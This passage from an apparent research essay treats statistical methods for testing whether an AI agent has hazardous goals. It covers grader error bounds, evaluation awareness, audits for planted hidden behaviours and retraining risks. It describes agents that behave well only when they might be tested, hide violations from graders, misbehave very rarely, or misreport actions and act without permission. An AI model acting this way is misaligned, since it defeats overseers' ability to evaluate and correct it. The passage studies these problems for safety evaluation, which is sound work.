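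Testers can fix this by recording each candidate's rank and checking whether the candidate itself is correct. They can then use the same audit to work out the reliability for many different numbers of candidates. For a given accuracy, the number of checks they need grows only with the logarithm of the largest number of candidates, although the number of candidates they must generate can grow in proportion to that largest number. In the same coding data, spreading 500 checks across the important ranks, instead of evenly over all candidates, reduced the 95th percentile of the largest error over all numbers of candidates from 1 to 100. It fell from 0.143 to 0.060. Fitas assumes that the candidates are independent and that the scorer does not change.

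### When language models grade the runs

If nothing restricts the errors of the language models that grade the runs, the violation rate could be anything from 0 to 1. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen et al.) proves this in a few lines. Agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are right, because graders that learned from similar data may miss the same violations.

Let θ be the true violation rate, and let u stand for everything the graders say about a run. Write p(u) for the overall probability of u, q₁(u) for its probability when the run contains a violation, and q₀(u) for its probability when it does not. These must satisfy

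p(u) = (1−θ)·q₀(u) + θ·q₁(u).

Suppose the graders ignore the truth, so that q₀ and q₁ both equal p. The equation then holds for every θ from 0 to 1. Assuming that graders flag violations at least as often as clean runs doesn't narrow this range, because graders that flag both equally often satisfy the assumption.

The same argument limits any confidence interval. If uninformative graders are possible, the data have the same distribution whatever θ is. A valid interval must therefore include 0 with probability at least 1−α, and also 1 with probability at least 1−α. It then includes both, and so covers the whole range from 0 to 1, with probability at least 1−2α. With α = 0.05, a valid interval must be uninformative at least 90% of the time.

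Evidence about the graders' accuracy changes this. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of violations that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. Suppose outside evidence shows that the sensitivity is at least s and the specificity at least t. If the grader flags a share f of all runs, then

(f + t − 1)/t ≤ θ ≤ f/s.

The upper bound holds because the flagged runs include at least a share s of the violations, so f ≥ sθ. The lower bound holds because the flagged runs include at most all of the violations and a share 1−t of the clean runs, so f ≤ θ + (1−t)(1−θ). A negative lower bound becomes 0, and an upper bound above 1 becomes 1. With f = 0.03, s = 0.8 and t = 0.98, the range is about 0.010 to 0.038. This excludes the high rates that goals B and C require but does not establish the low rate that A requires. Chen and colleagues prove that the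 range is sharp for a single grader that answers yes or no.

When violations are rare, the lower bound depends heavily on specificity. If t were 0.97 instead of 0.98, false alarms could explain every flag and the lower bound would be zero. People can reduce this problem with little work by reviewing the flagged runs. Suppose they review 30 flags from 1,000 runs and confirm 25. If the reviewers are right and we ignore sampling error, the violation rate is between 0.025 and 0.025/0.8, or about 0.031.

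The less sensitive the grader, the more unflagged runs testers need to reject a goal. If goal C is true, the violation rate in U is at least 0.05, so a grader with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 flags at least 4% of runs. Testers then need 74 unflagged runs to reject C, instead of the 59 they would need with a perfect grader. In ScopeBench, a mechanical check and an AI judge found 54 violations between them, of which the check found only 17. If the judge was right, and the check had the same sensitivity for the invented agent, rejecting C would take 189 unflagged runs.

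### The sampling error of the calibration

Testers have to estimate s and t from runs with known labels, and these estimates have their own sampling error. Suppose the grader flags 90 of 100 known violations and 5 of 500 known clean runs. In a separate evaluation, it flags 30 of 1,000 runs. The testers need exact upper and lower bounds for the flagged share, and exact lower bounds for sensitivity and specificity. Allowing each of these four bounds a 1.25% chance of error keeps the chance that any of them is wrong to at most 5%.

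The flagged share is then between about 0.019 and 0.044, the sensitivity is at least 0.81, and the specificity is at least 0.974. The interval for the violation rate is 0 to about 0.055, which includes both low and high rates. If the testers knew for certain that the sensitivity was at least 0.90 and the specificity at least 0.99, they would need only the two bounds on the flagged share, and the interval would be about 0.010 to 0.047, which excludes the high rates. In this example, more labeled runs for calibration could settle the question without any new runs of the agent.

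Chen and colleagues applied the bounds to 1,000 text responses, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. If GPT-4's estimated accuracy is treated as exact, its answers give a range of 0.497 to 0.707 for the toxic share. Allowing for sampling error in the calibration widens the range to 0.468 to 0.744. Both ranges contain the true share.

The range also depends on whether testers record which model flagged each response. With three named models and their separate accuracies, the range was again 0.497 to 0.707. With only the number of models that flagged each response, it widened to 0.348 to 0.731, because the count does not show whether a flag came from the most accurate model or the least accurate one. A second set had 28,194 responses but only these counts, and its range was 0.554 to 1. Its size made the sampling error small but did not remove the uncertainty about which models had flagged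 each response.

Calibration also requires the grader to be as accurate on the new runs as on the labeled ones. An agent that hides its violations could lower the grader's sensitivity, and testers with only one yes/no grader would have no warning. The lower bound never exceeds the upper bound, whatever share of runs the grader flags, so the results can never contradict the assumed accuracy. With several graders, the ranges may not overlap, which would show that at least one assumed accuracy is wrong. But the ranges can also overlap when all the graders miss the same violations, so people still need to check some of the unflagged runs.

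## Goals that behave differently under test

Goal D would stay in the confidence region even with perfect labels and unlimited runs, because an agent that behaves well whenever it might be in a test can produce the same results as an agent with the harmless goal A.

### Why more testing does not help

Santos-Grueiro proves a general version of this. In his framework, an *evaluation regime* E is a finite test protocol that determines which histories (sequences of inputs and actions) the testers can observe. The agent may also receive an *awareness signal* Z(E), which is any information statistically related to whether it is in a test. The signal could be an explicit statement or a cue as slight as a prompt's formatting, and it need not identify tests with certainty. A hypothesis θ gives the probability π_θ(a | h, z) that the agent takes action a after history h when the signal has the value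 z.

*Evaluation awareness* means that the agent's actions depend on this signal. The definition covers both an agent that deliberately behaves well in tests and a brittle agent that relies on a feature all the tests happen to share. Santos-Grueiro treats them alike because they can behave the same way in the test.

The *indistinguishability set*, his version of the identified set, contains every hypothesis that is behaviourally equivalent to the true one. His theorem has three assumptions:

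1. Testers observe behaviour only on a finite set of histories.
2. The possible hypotheses include some under which the agent's actions depend on the signal.
3. Two of the hypotheses imply the same actions throughout the test and different actions outside it.

No behavioural test within that regime can then distinguish those two hypotheses. The probability of a test record is the probability of the testers' inputs times the probability of the agent's actions, averaged over the signals that occur in tests. The inputs do not depend on the hypothesis, and by assumption 3 the actions have the same probabilities under both hypotheses. The records therefore have the same distribution under both, however many runs the testers make.

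The theorem depends mainly on Assumption 3. It shows what follows if a goal like D is possible for a given system, but not whether such a goal is possible. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional, and notes that testers might still identify the goal of a system too simple to represent its context. In his view, benchmarks validly measure behaviour within their own range, and the mistake is to extend their results beyond it. He does not claim that testing is useless or that good behaviour is a sign of deception.

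He also simulated a toy problem in which an agent must cross a grid containing lava. The bridge has visible guardrails in every test layout but in only half of the deployment layouts. One agent always avoids the lava, and another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 simulated episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time under test conditions and the second failed 0.008% of the time. Under deployment conditions, they failed 0.024% and 48.4% of the time, respectively.

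### A limit on the difference

Testers can still bound the deployment rate if they know how much deployment differs from the test. Let the input x be everything the agent encounters in a run, including its instructions, its files and the way its tools respond. Let P(x) be the probability of x in condition U and Q(x) its probability in deployment. The *total variation distance* V is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common.

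For a fixed policy, let f(x) be the probability that the agent oversteps when it meets x. The difference between the violation rates in deployment and in U is then

p_D − p_U = Σ f(x)·(Q(x) − P(x)) ≤ V.

The sum is largest, and equals V, if the agent always oversteps on inputs that are more common in deployment (f(x) = 1 where Q(x) > P(x)) and never on the others (f(x) = 0). The same argument limits the difference in the other direction, which matters for a system that misbehaves in tests because it believes nothing real is at stake.

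In the lava example, layouts without guardrails have probability 0 in the test and 0.5 in deployment, so V is 0.5 if nothing else differs. The second agent's failure rate rises by 0.484, which is close to this limit.

After 300 clean runs in U, the violation rate there is below 0.0099 with 95% confidence. If V is 0.2, the violation rate in deployment is below about 0.21 with the same confidence. Unlimited clean runs would lower this bound only to 0.20. D implies a violation rate of at least 0.05 in deployment, so 300 clean runs exclude it only if V is below about 0.04.

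Santos-Grueiro derives a related bound from *mutual information*, which measures how much the signal reveals about whether the agent is in a test. The agent's action cannot reveal more about this than the signal does. If tests and deployment are equally likely and the mutual information is I, measured in natural units, the distance between the agent's action distributions in the two settings is at most √(2I). For example, an I of 0.02 gives a limit of 0.2. I can be as high as 0.69, but the bound is useless above 0.5 because the distance can never exceed 1.

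Both V and I depend on the full distributions of inputs, which nobody can write down for a real deployment. A classifier that labels inputs as "test" or "deployment" still gives a lower bound on V. If it labels 60% of deployment inputs and 25% of test inputs as "deployment", V is at least 0.35, because V is the largest such difference that any classifier could achieve.

A classifier's failure to tell test runs from deployed ones therefore does not show that V is small. Suppose a script created all the test files exactly on the minute, while only one deployment file in sixty was created on the minute. V is then at least 59/60, or about 0.98. A classifier that uses only the wording of the tasks might do no better than chance, yet an agent that looks at timestamps could behave differently in nearly every deployed run.

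### How well current models recognise tests

Researchers often use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's ability to tell tests from deployment, whether or not that ability affects what the model does. Goal D requires some of this ability, but many systems could have it without having Goal D.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 language models 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use. They asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. Their main measure, *AUROC*, is the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random transcript of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three companies whose closed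 models they tested, the newest model scored highest. They also cite Needham and colleagues (2025), who found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

These scores imply lower bounds on V. No cutoff on a classifier's score can separate the two kinds of transcript by more than V, so an AUROC of a requires

V ≥ 1 − √(2(1−a)).

An AUROC of 0.76 implies a distance of at least 0.31, and an AUROC of 0.89 implies at least 0.53. If the distance between an evaluation and its deployment were at least 0.53, the bound on the deployment rate would be no lower than about 0.54, even after 300 clean runs.

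We can't apply those figures directly to another evaluation. The test transcripts contained many short questions and answers, while the deployment transcripts leaned towards coding, so some of the separation may come from subject matter. Some may also come from the models' replies, which the transcripts include along with the inputs. In a separate experiment on deployment transcripts, Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores.

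Li and colleagues treat their method as an upper bound on awareness, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. The bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which they acknowledge nobody has tested, and if the questions are the right ones. In their results, using a fixed set of questions lowered AUROC by up to 0.08. A poor score therefore gives someone who wants to exclude D only a lower bound on what the model can recognise, and even less information about V.

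Other researchers look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), models learn to make this distinction internally without being explicitly trained to.

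*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a method for translating a model's activations into text. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction accurate. They applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 at 50 random points in each transcript, and counted the model as aware of being tested if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

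By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned in its output that it might be in a test. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work, the method flagged 2, both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as a rough noise level, but the exact 95% interval for 2 out of 50 runs from 0.5% to 13.7%, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness. Their experiments provide better evidence, since adding an internal direction associated with testing raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it.

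The percentages are not the model's own estimates of how likely it is to be in a test. The method also misses some cases. In an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 points often missed the relevant passage.

### What models do not say

*Verbalised* awareness, where a model writes that it may be in a test, is the easiest kind to count. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that verbalised awareness rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that do not write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but they did not clearly behave as if they were unaware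 of being tested.

A fall in the verbalised rate could therefore mean that the model recognises fewer tests or just that it mentions them less. For example, the system card for Opus 4.6, the developer's published account of the model's tests, reports less verbalised awareness than for the previous Opus model. But *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes a passage stating that the model can often distinguish evaluations from real deployment without saying so.

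Later system cards describe similar problems. In May 2026, Anthropic reported "concerning hints" related to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8. In June, it described the rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and said the awareness was not always verbalised. It also found significantly more verbalised awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. A third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, *Section 4a*, reports internal evidence that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of behavioural audit transcripts.

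These measurements make it hard to defend the assumption that current models cannot tell when they are being tested, but none of them shows that a model has goal D.

### Runs from deployment itself

The most direct way to exclude D is to sample runs from deployment, where D predicts violations. Suppose the developer begins a limited release and picks completed runs at random. As with goal C in condition U, 59 clean runs are enough to reject D if D implies a violation rate of at least 0.05 in that release.

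If testers choose which runs to examine after the runs end, nothing in the agent's inputs can reveal the choice. The runs must also be independent and correctly labeled, and correct labeling is harder when real tasks have no known answer. Testers get this evidence only after the agent has had real permissions. If the agent oversteps in 5% of runs, it will commit about 50 violations in a release of 1,000 runs before anyone reviews the sample.

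The result applies only to the release the testers sampled. An agent with goal D might suspect that a limited release is a test and start to overstep only after a wider one. New customers and tasks can also change the inputs. To extend the result to later deployment, the testers must also bound a second distance, between the inputs in the early release and those that come later.

### Tests closer to deployment

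Testers could instead make the test more like deployment before release. For example, they could randomly sample recorded tasks from an earlier system's deployment and replay them in a sandbox. If the replay differs from the real task in at most 3% of cases, and the new agent will receive the same mix of tasks, V is at most 0.03. After 300 clean replays, the deployment rate would be below 0.04, which excludes D.

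The 3% is an estimate with its own error. If the testers allow a 2.5% chance of error for the distance and 2.5% for the violation rate, 300 clean runs put the violation rate in testing below 0.0122. The upper bound on the distance must then be below about 0.038. Somebody has to estimate the distance by comparing replays with the original tasks, and they will catch only the differences they think to look for. The chance of error therefore accounts for the sampling of tasks but not for cues that everybody overlooked.

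OpenAI researchers proposed a method in 2025 in which, according to Li and colleagues, the tester removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the new model write a replacement. The earlier replies still come from another model, which can be a cue that the conversation is a test. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages, but the identity of the original model still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance in scores. They recommend using deployment transcripts from the same family of models.

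Rewriting artificial prompts may also help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude make the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a casual request from someone in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise. This suggests that V has become smaller, but not that it is below 0.04.

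### Evidence from inside the system

Two goals that produce the same actions in a test might still produce different activations, so Santos-Grueiro suggests adding internal states to the data. In theory, this shrinks the identified set if A and D imply different distributions of activations on some test inputs. He does not claim that current tools can reliably find such a difference.

Testers can reject D at the 5% level after an internal audit finds nothing only if the audit detects D at least 95% of the time when it is present. Researchers can estimate detection rates by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it.

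Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses each time. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten matched the hidden behaviour.

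With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model generate many text fragments for the target to continue, and did not use activations. On the easiest group of models to audit, tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confession, the same tools did slightly worse than conversation alone. Average success across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest group.

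If D were as easy to find as the average behaviour in this benchmark, an audit with the best tool would miss it 42% of the time. Four independent audits would all miss it about 3% of the time, but audits of one model are not independent. For example, one planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. Conversation rarely revealed it and none of the internal tools helped, so repeating those audits would usually miss it again. But a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation found it in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 investigations of another.

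These rates may be too optimistic for a real audit, in which nobody can check ten guesses against a known answer. They also don't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden goal in a model without one. The planted behaviours came from narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that emerges during ordinary training. However, Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model as the investigator and expect further work on the tools to improve the results.

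Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model had learned to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. Auditing agents with access to the text descriptions of activations sometimes found this motive without seeing any training data. According to a summary by Noqta, they succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for other methods.

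Agents that could search the model's early training documents did well without the activation tool, because those documents described the motive. For a planted goal, the training data may therefore reveal more than the activations. Searching the documents would not work for a goal that none of them describes.

Internal evidence is more useful when it is positive. If the activations pointed to D and independent checks confirmed this, the developer would have a reason to stop that clean runs could not provide, however many there were. The checks are needed because the text descriptions often contain false details.

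### Whether such goals are improbable

A developer might reply that D is too unlikely to worry about, because behaving well only in possible tests requires a more complicated rule than behaving well everywhere, and training may favour simple rules. Santos-Grueiro answers that he used ordinary fine-tuning to make a small language model's behaviour depend on an evaluation cue. This shows that training can produce such behaviour. But he trained the model towards it on purpose, so we cannot infer from this how often it would arise by accident.

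The developer may be right, but this is an assumption about training that clean runs do not support. Suppose the developer initially gives A a probability of 90%, B and C 4% each, and D 2%, and expects the same test rates under A and D. A long clean record nearly eliminates B and C. The ratio of A to D stays at 45 to 1, so the probability of D rises from 2% to 2.2%.

Evidence can change the ratio if it is more likely under one of A and D than the other. If an audit would detect D 58% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the probability of D from 2.2% to about 0.9%. Studies of how often similar training produces test-dependent goals could justify a lower starting probability. Without such evidence, a developer can assign D a probability below 0.1% after the evaluation only if they assigned it about 0.1% or less before the first run.

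## Testing the claim that no hazardous goal remains

The *no-hazard claim* is that no goal on the hazard list remains consistent with the evaluation evidence. The natural rule is for a developer to make this claim whenever the confidence region contains no hazardous goal. The developer needs to know how often this rule leads to an error.

### The burden of proof

A test rejects its null hypothesis only when the evidence against it is strong. If the null were that the agent is harmless, neither five clean runs nor an evaluation with no runs would reject it, so the developer would do best by testing as little as possible.

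The null hypothesis should therefore be that at least one hazardous goal lies in the identified set. Five clean runs provide little evidence against it, because an agent with goal C could produce them up to 77% of the time in the unmonitored condition U. The developer has to plan an evaluation large enough to reject every hazardous goal.

Let H be the hazard list, R_n the confidence region and Θ₀(P) the identified set. The null hypothesis is that H and Θ₀(P) have at least one member in common. The testers *clear* the agent if R_n contains no member of H, and a *false clearance* is a clearance when the null is true. Point coverage, which protects each member of the identified set separately, is enough to keep the probability of a false clearance at or below α:

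1. Suppose the null is true, and pick a hazardous goal h that lies in the identified set.
2. If the testers clear the agent, R_n contains no hazardous goal, so it does not contain h.
3. By point coverage, R_n misses h with probability at most α.
4. The testers therefore clear the agent with probability at most α.

Step 3 works because h depends only on the true distribution of the data, not on the sample. If the region is valid in finite samples, so is this limit.

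The same limit applies to clearing an agent whose true goal is hazardous. If the predicted rates are right, that goal lies in the identified set, so the null is true.

The testers should clear the agent only if the region also contains at least one harmless goal. An empty region contains no hazardous goals, but it suggests that the list or its rates are wrong. The extra condition makes clearance rarer, so the limit of α still holds.

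### A long hazard list needs no correction

A longer list of goals usually requires stricter tests for set coverage, but not for clearance, because a false clearance requires wrongly rejecting every hazardous goal that fits the evidence. If three such goals fit, the chance of wrongly rejecting all three can't exceed the chance of wrongly rejecting any particular one.

Statisticians call this an *intersection–union test*. Roger Berger developed it in 1982 for acceptance sampling, in which a buyer accepts a batch of goods only if it meets every quality standard. The null hypothesis is that at least one hazardous goal fits, which is a union. The tester rejects it only if every individual test rejects, which is an intersection. Each individual test can be run at the full level α, however many goals are on the list, and can be one of the tests that Canay and Shaikh use to build a region.

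A *p-value* is the highest probability that a hypothesis allows for results at least as unfavourable to it as those observed. The p-value of the whole test is the largest on the list, so the combined result is only as strong as the weakest individual one. After 59 clean runs of the invented agent in each condition, the p-values are 0.002 for goal B, 0.0485 for C and 1 for D, which makes the combined p-value 1.

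Set coverage is necessary when the developer gives the full list of surviving goals to someone who will act on all of them. Suppose a security team promises to install an alarm for every hazardous goal that the evidence leaves open. Five such goals fit the evidence, and the testers check each one at the 5% level on separate runs. The probability that they wrongly reject all five, and so wrongly conclude that no hazardous goal remains, is about three in ten million. But the probability that they wrongly reject at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and the team would then leave a hazardous goal without the alarm it promised.

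To keep that chance at 5%, the testers could test each goal at the 1% level. For goals that predict a violation rate of at least 0.05, this requires 90 clean runs per goal instead of 59. If the team only wants an alarm for the agent's actual goal, point coverage is enough.

### The cost in power

The rule makes it hard for harmless agents to pass. Suppose none of ten hazardous goals fits the agent, and each test has *power* of 0.9, meaning a 90% chance of rejecting its goal. If the tests are independent, the testers reject all ten goals with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To clear such an agent nine times out of ten, each test would need power of about 0.99.

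For example, let each of ten hazardous goals predict a violation rate of at least 0.05 in its own condition. The agent is harmless but not perfect, and oversteps in 0.2% of runs everywhere. The testers can choose among designs that all limit false clearance to 5%:

| Runs per condition | Violations allowed in each | Chance of passing one condition | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 89% | 31% |
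| 93 | 1 | 98.5% | 86% |
| 124 | 2 | 99.8% | 98% |

The smallest evaluation that can reject a goal is therefore a poor choice for a long list of goals. With about twice as many runs, the harmless agent goes from probably failing to almost certainly passing, and the protection against false clearance stays the same. If the harmless agent overstepped in 1% of runs, the 59-run design would clear it only about 0.3% of the time.

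Testers can also look for conditions in which several hazardous goals predict violations. If all ten goals predicted a violation rate of at least 0.05 in the same condition, testers could reject all ten with the same 59 clean runs, and the agent in the example would pass 89% of the time.

### A smallest rate for every hazardous goal

Each hazardous goal must also predict some minimum rate of violations. Excluding a goal takes 59 clean runs if that minimum is 0.05, 299 if it is 0.01, and 29,956 if it is 0.0001. If the list contains the goal "overstep occasionally, at any rate above zero", no number of clean runs can exclude it.

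A better statistical method would not help. An agent that oversteps at rate r produces a clean record in n runs with probability (1−r)ⁿ, so the probability of any test result can differ by at most 1 − (1−r)ⁿ between this agent and one that never oversteps. A test that wrongly clears the overstepping agent at most 5% of the time can therefore clear the harmless one at most 5% + 1 − (1−r)ⁿ of the time. With 300 runs and r = 0.0001, the test can clear the harmless agent at most about 8% of the time.

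The developer has to base the minimum rate on how much harm would be acceptable. If customers will run the agent a million times, a rate of 0.0001 means about 100 violations. Setting the minimum at 0.05 makes the evaluation affordable, but then an agent that commits violations in 3% of runs matches no hazardous goal, however serious the violations are.

Very low rates of misbehavior are a practical concern, because a system that could choose to misbehave once in 10,000 runs would probably pass any evaluation of a few hundred runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, has a section on intentionally taking actions very rarely, which Anthropic lists among the capabilities related to evading safeguards.

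### Retraining until the test is passed

The limit of α applies to one planned evaluation of one system. Developers usually evaluate a version, find problems, train it further and evaluate again. If ten successive versions all have a hazardous goal and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false clearance can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the tests are not independent because they share prompts, that chance could in principle reach 50%.

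These are worst cases. If the first three versions have the hazardous goal and retraining then removes it, only those three could be falsely cleared, and the chance that any of them is cleared is at most about 14%. But the developer can't assume that the retraining worked, since the test is supposed to establish that.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example of a version that failed. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI cancelled the release and hoped to train the same base model further. This was sensible, but any later version built this way would be another attempt.

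A developer who knows the maximum number of attempts can divide α among them. With ten attempts, each test runs at the 0.5% level, and excluding a rate of 0.05 takes 104 clean runs instead of 59. If the number is unknown, the developer can halve the permitted error each time, allowing 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second and 0.625% for the third. These attempts require 72, 86 and 99 clean runs, and the total permitted error never exceeds 5%.

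Developers may find it hard to count their attempts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. The company uses the results to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Each of these decisions could in principle count as an attempt.

A simpler approach is to keep a final test separate from the development evaluations. The developer can consult those evaluations as often as they like and choose the version that does best. Somebody else then tests that version once, on fresh runs in conditions that were not used in its training. The chance of a false clearance is again at most α, however the developer chose the version. If the version fails, a second final test needs its own share of the permitted error and, ideally, new conditions.

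Retraining can also make the identification problem worse. Suppose an agent has goal C and oversteps in U, and the developer trains it on those runs until it stops overstepping. It may now have goal A, or it may have learned to recognise situations like U and behave well only there, which is goal D. Both goals are consistent with no overstepping in the next evaluation, and dividing α more strictly does not distinguish between them.

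Developers build tests from known failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures during internal use that the company's existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and improved the model's alignment before restoring limited access. A clean result on such evaluations is good evidence that those failures have become rarer, but weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen. An early risk report by Anthropic (2025) has an appendix on how alignment evaluations influenced training, which readers need to know to judge how independent a final test was.

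### Dropped results and late changes to the list

A developer can produce the same 40% problem with a single version of a system. Suppose the agent oversteps in exactly 5% of runs in U, and the developer does ten evaluations there of 59 runs each. The chance that at least one evaluation has no violations is about 39%. Together, the ten would contain about 30 violations on average, but a reader who sees only the clean one would wrongly exclude goal C.

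Leaving out a whole condition does not help the developer in the same way, because without any runs in U, goal C has a p-value of 1 and stays in the region. An advantage of putting the burden of proof on the developer is that missing evidence can prevent a clearance but not produce one.

The hazard list is easier to manipulate. After 30 clean runs in each condition, the invented agent's region is {A, C, D}. A developer could then raise the minimum rate for C from 0.05 to 0.10. The chance of 30 clean runs in U under C would fall to 0.9³⁰, or 0.042, and C would drop out of the region without another run. The record would still exclude rates of 0.10 and above with 95% confidence, because the exact bound covers all rates at once, but an agent that oversteps in 7% of unmonitored runs would no longer count as hazardous.

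The usual remedy is to publish a plan before testing. It should state the hazards and their minimum rates, the conditions, what counts as a violation, the number of runs, the method, and the share of α for this attempt. OpenAI researchers did something similar for GPT-5.4, as described in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. They used real conversations with earlier models to predict how often the new model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, and fixed the predictions before looking at data from its use.

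Across four models, when a type of misbehaviour became significantly more or less common, the method had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for standard tests. Three of the models were analysed only after the real results were known, so the evidence from the fourth, GPT-5.4, is the most convincing.

A plan helps only if an outsider can check that the developer followed it. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One, Transluce, will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Another, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind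 its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how such removals affect its conclusions. These terms make bad results harder to hide, but outsiders may still be unable to check a good result if the evidence for it has been removed.

### What developers have published

No developer appears to have made the no-hazard claim in the form tested here, with a list of goals, minimum rates and a stated chance of error. Developers' published conclusions are mostly judgements about overall risk.

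Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Three weeks earlier, the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised this rating from "very low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 argues that this risk is "very low but not negligible". Such an argument can draw on much more than test runs, including the system's capabilities and how closely people monitor it, but nobody can calculate how often arguments of this kind lead to a wrong conclusion.

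*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model has the best scores to date on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and acknowledges that the company's alignment testing still has limits. The audit has roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). If 2,000 independent scenarios produced no violations, the violation rate would be below 0.15% with 95% confidence. But a better score than earlier models does not give the number of violations, so it supports no such bound.

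METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested whether Opus 5.5 would speed up AI research but did not try to assess the model's alignment, so its evaluation does not fill this gap. Anthropic was also able to review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

OpenAI has moved towards *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the term for an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further progress.

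In the same post, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. thezvi considers the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about the reliance on listing risks one by one, a weakness that a hazard list shares.

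By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company has not presented this evidence as a test of a hazard list. *How we measure alignment* describes tests for kinds of behaviour, such as bypassing restrictions, misleading users and exceeding permissions. OpenAI writes there that nobody can test a model in every possible situation.

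The closest thing to a no-hazard claim may be the set of four statements that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

To test the second statement with this method, Apollo would have to define subversion, choose the lowest rate that counts as a hazard in each kind of test, and fix the number of runs. The other statements concern evidence that test runs cannot supply. The last is especially useful because a clean record means little if nobody could have detected a violation.

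### One published result as a bound

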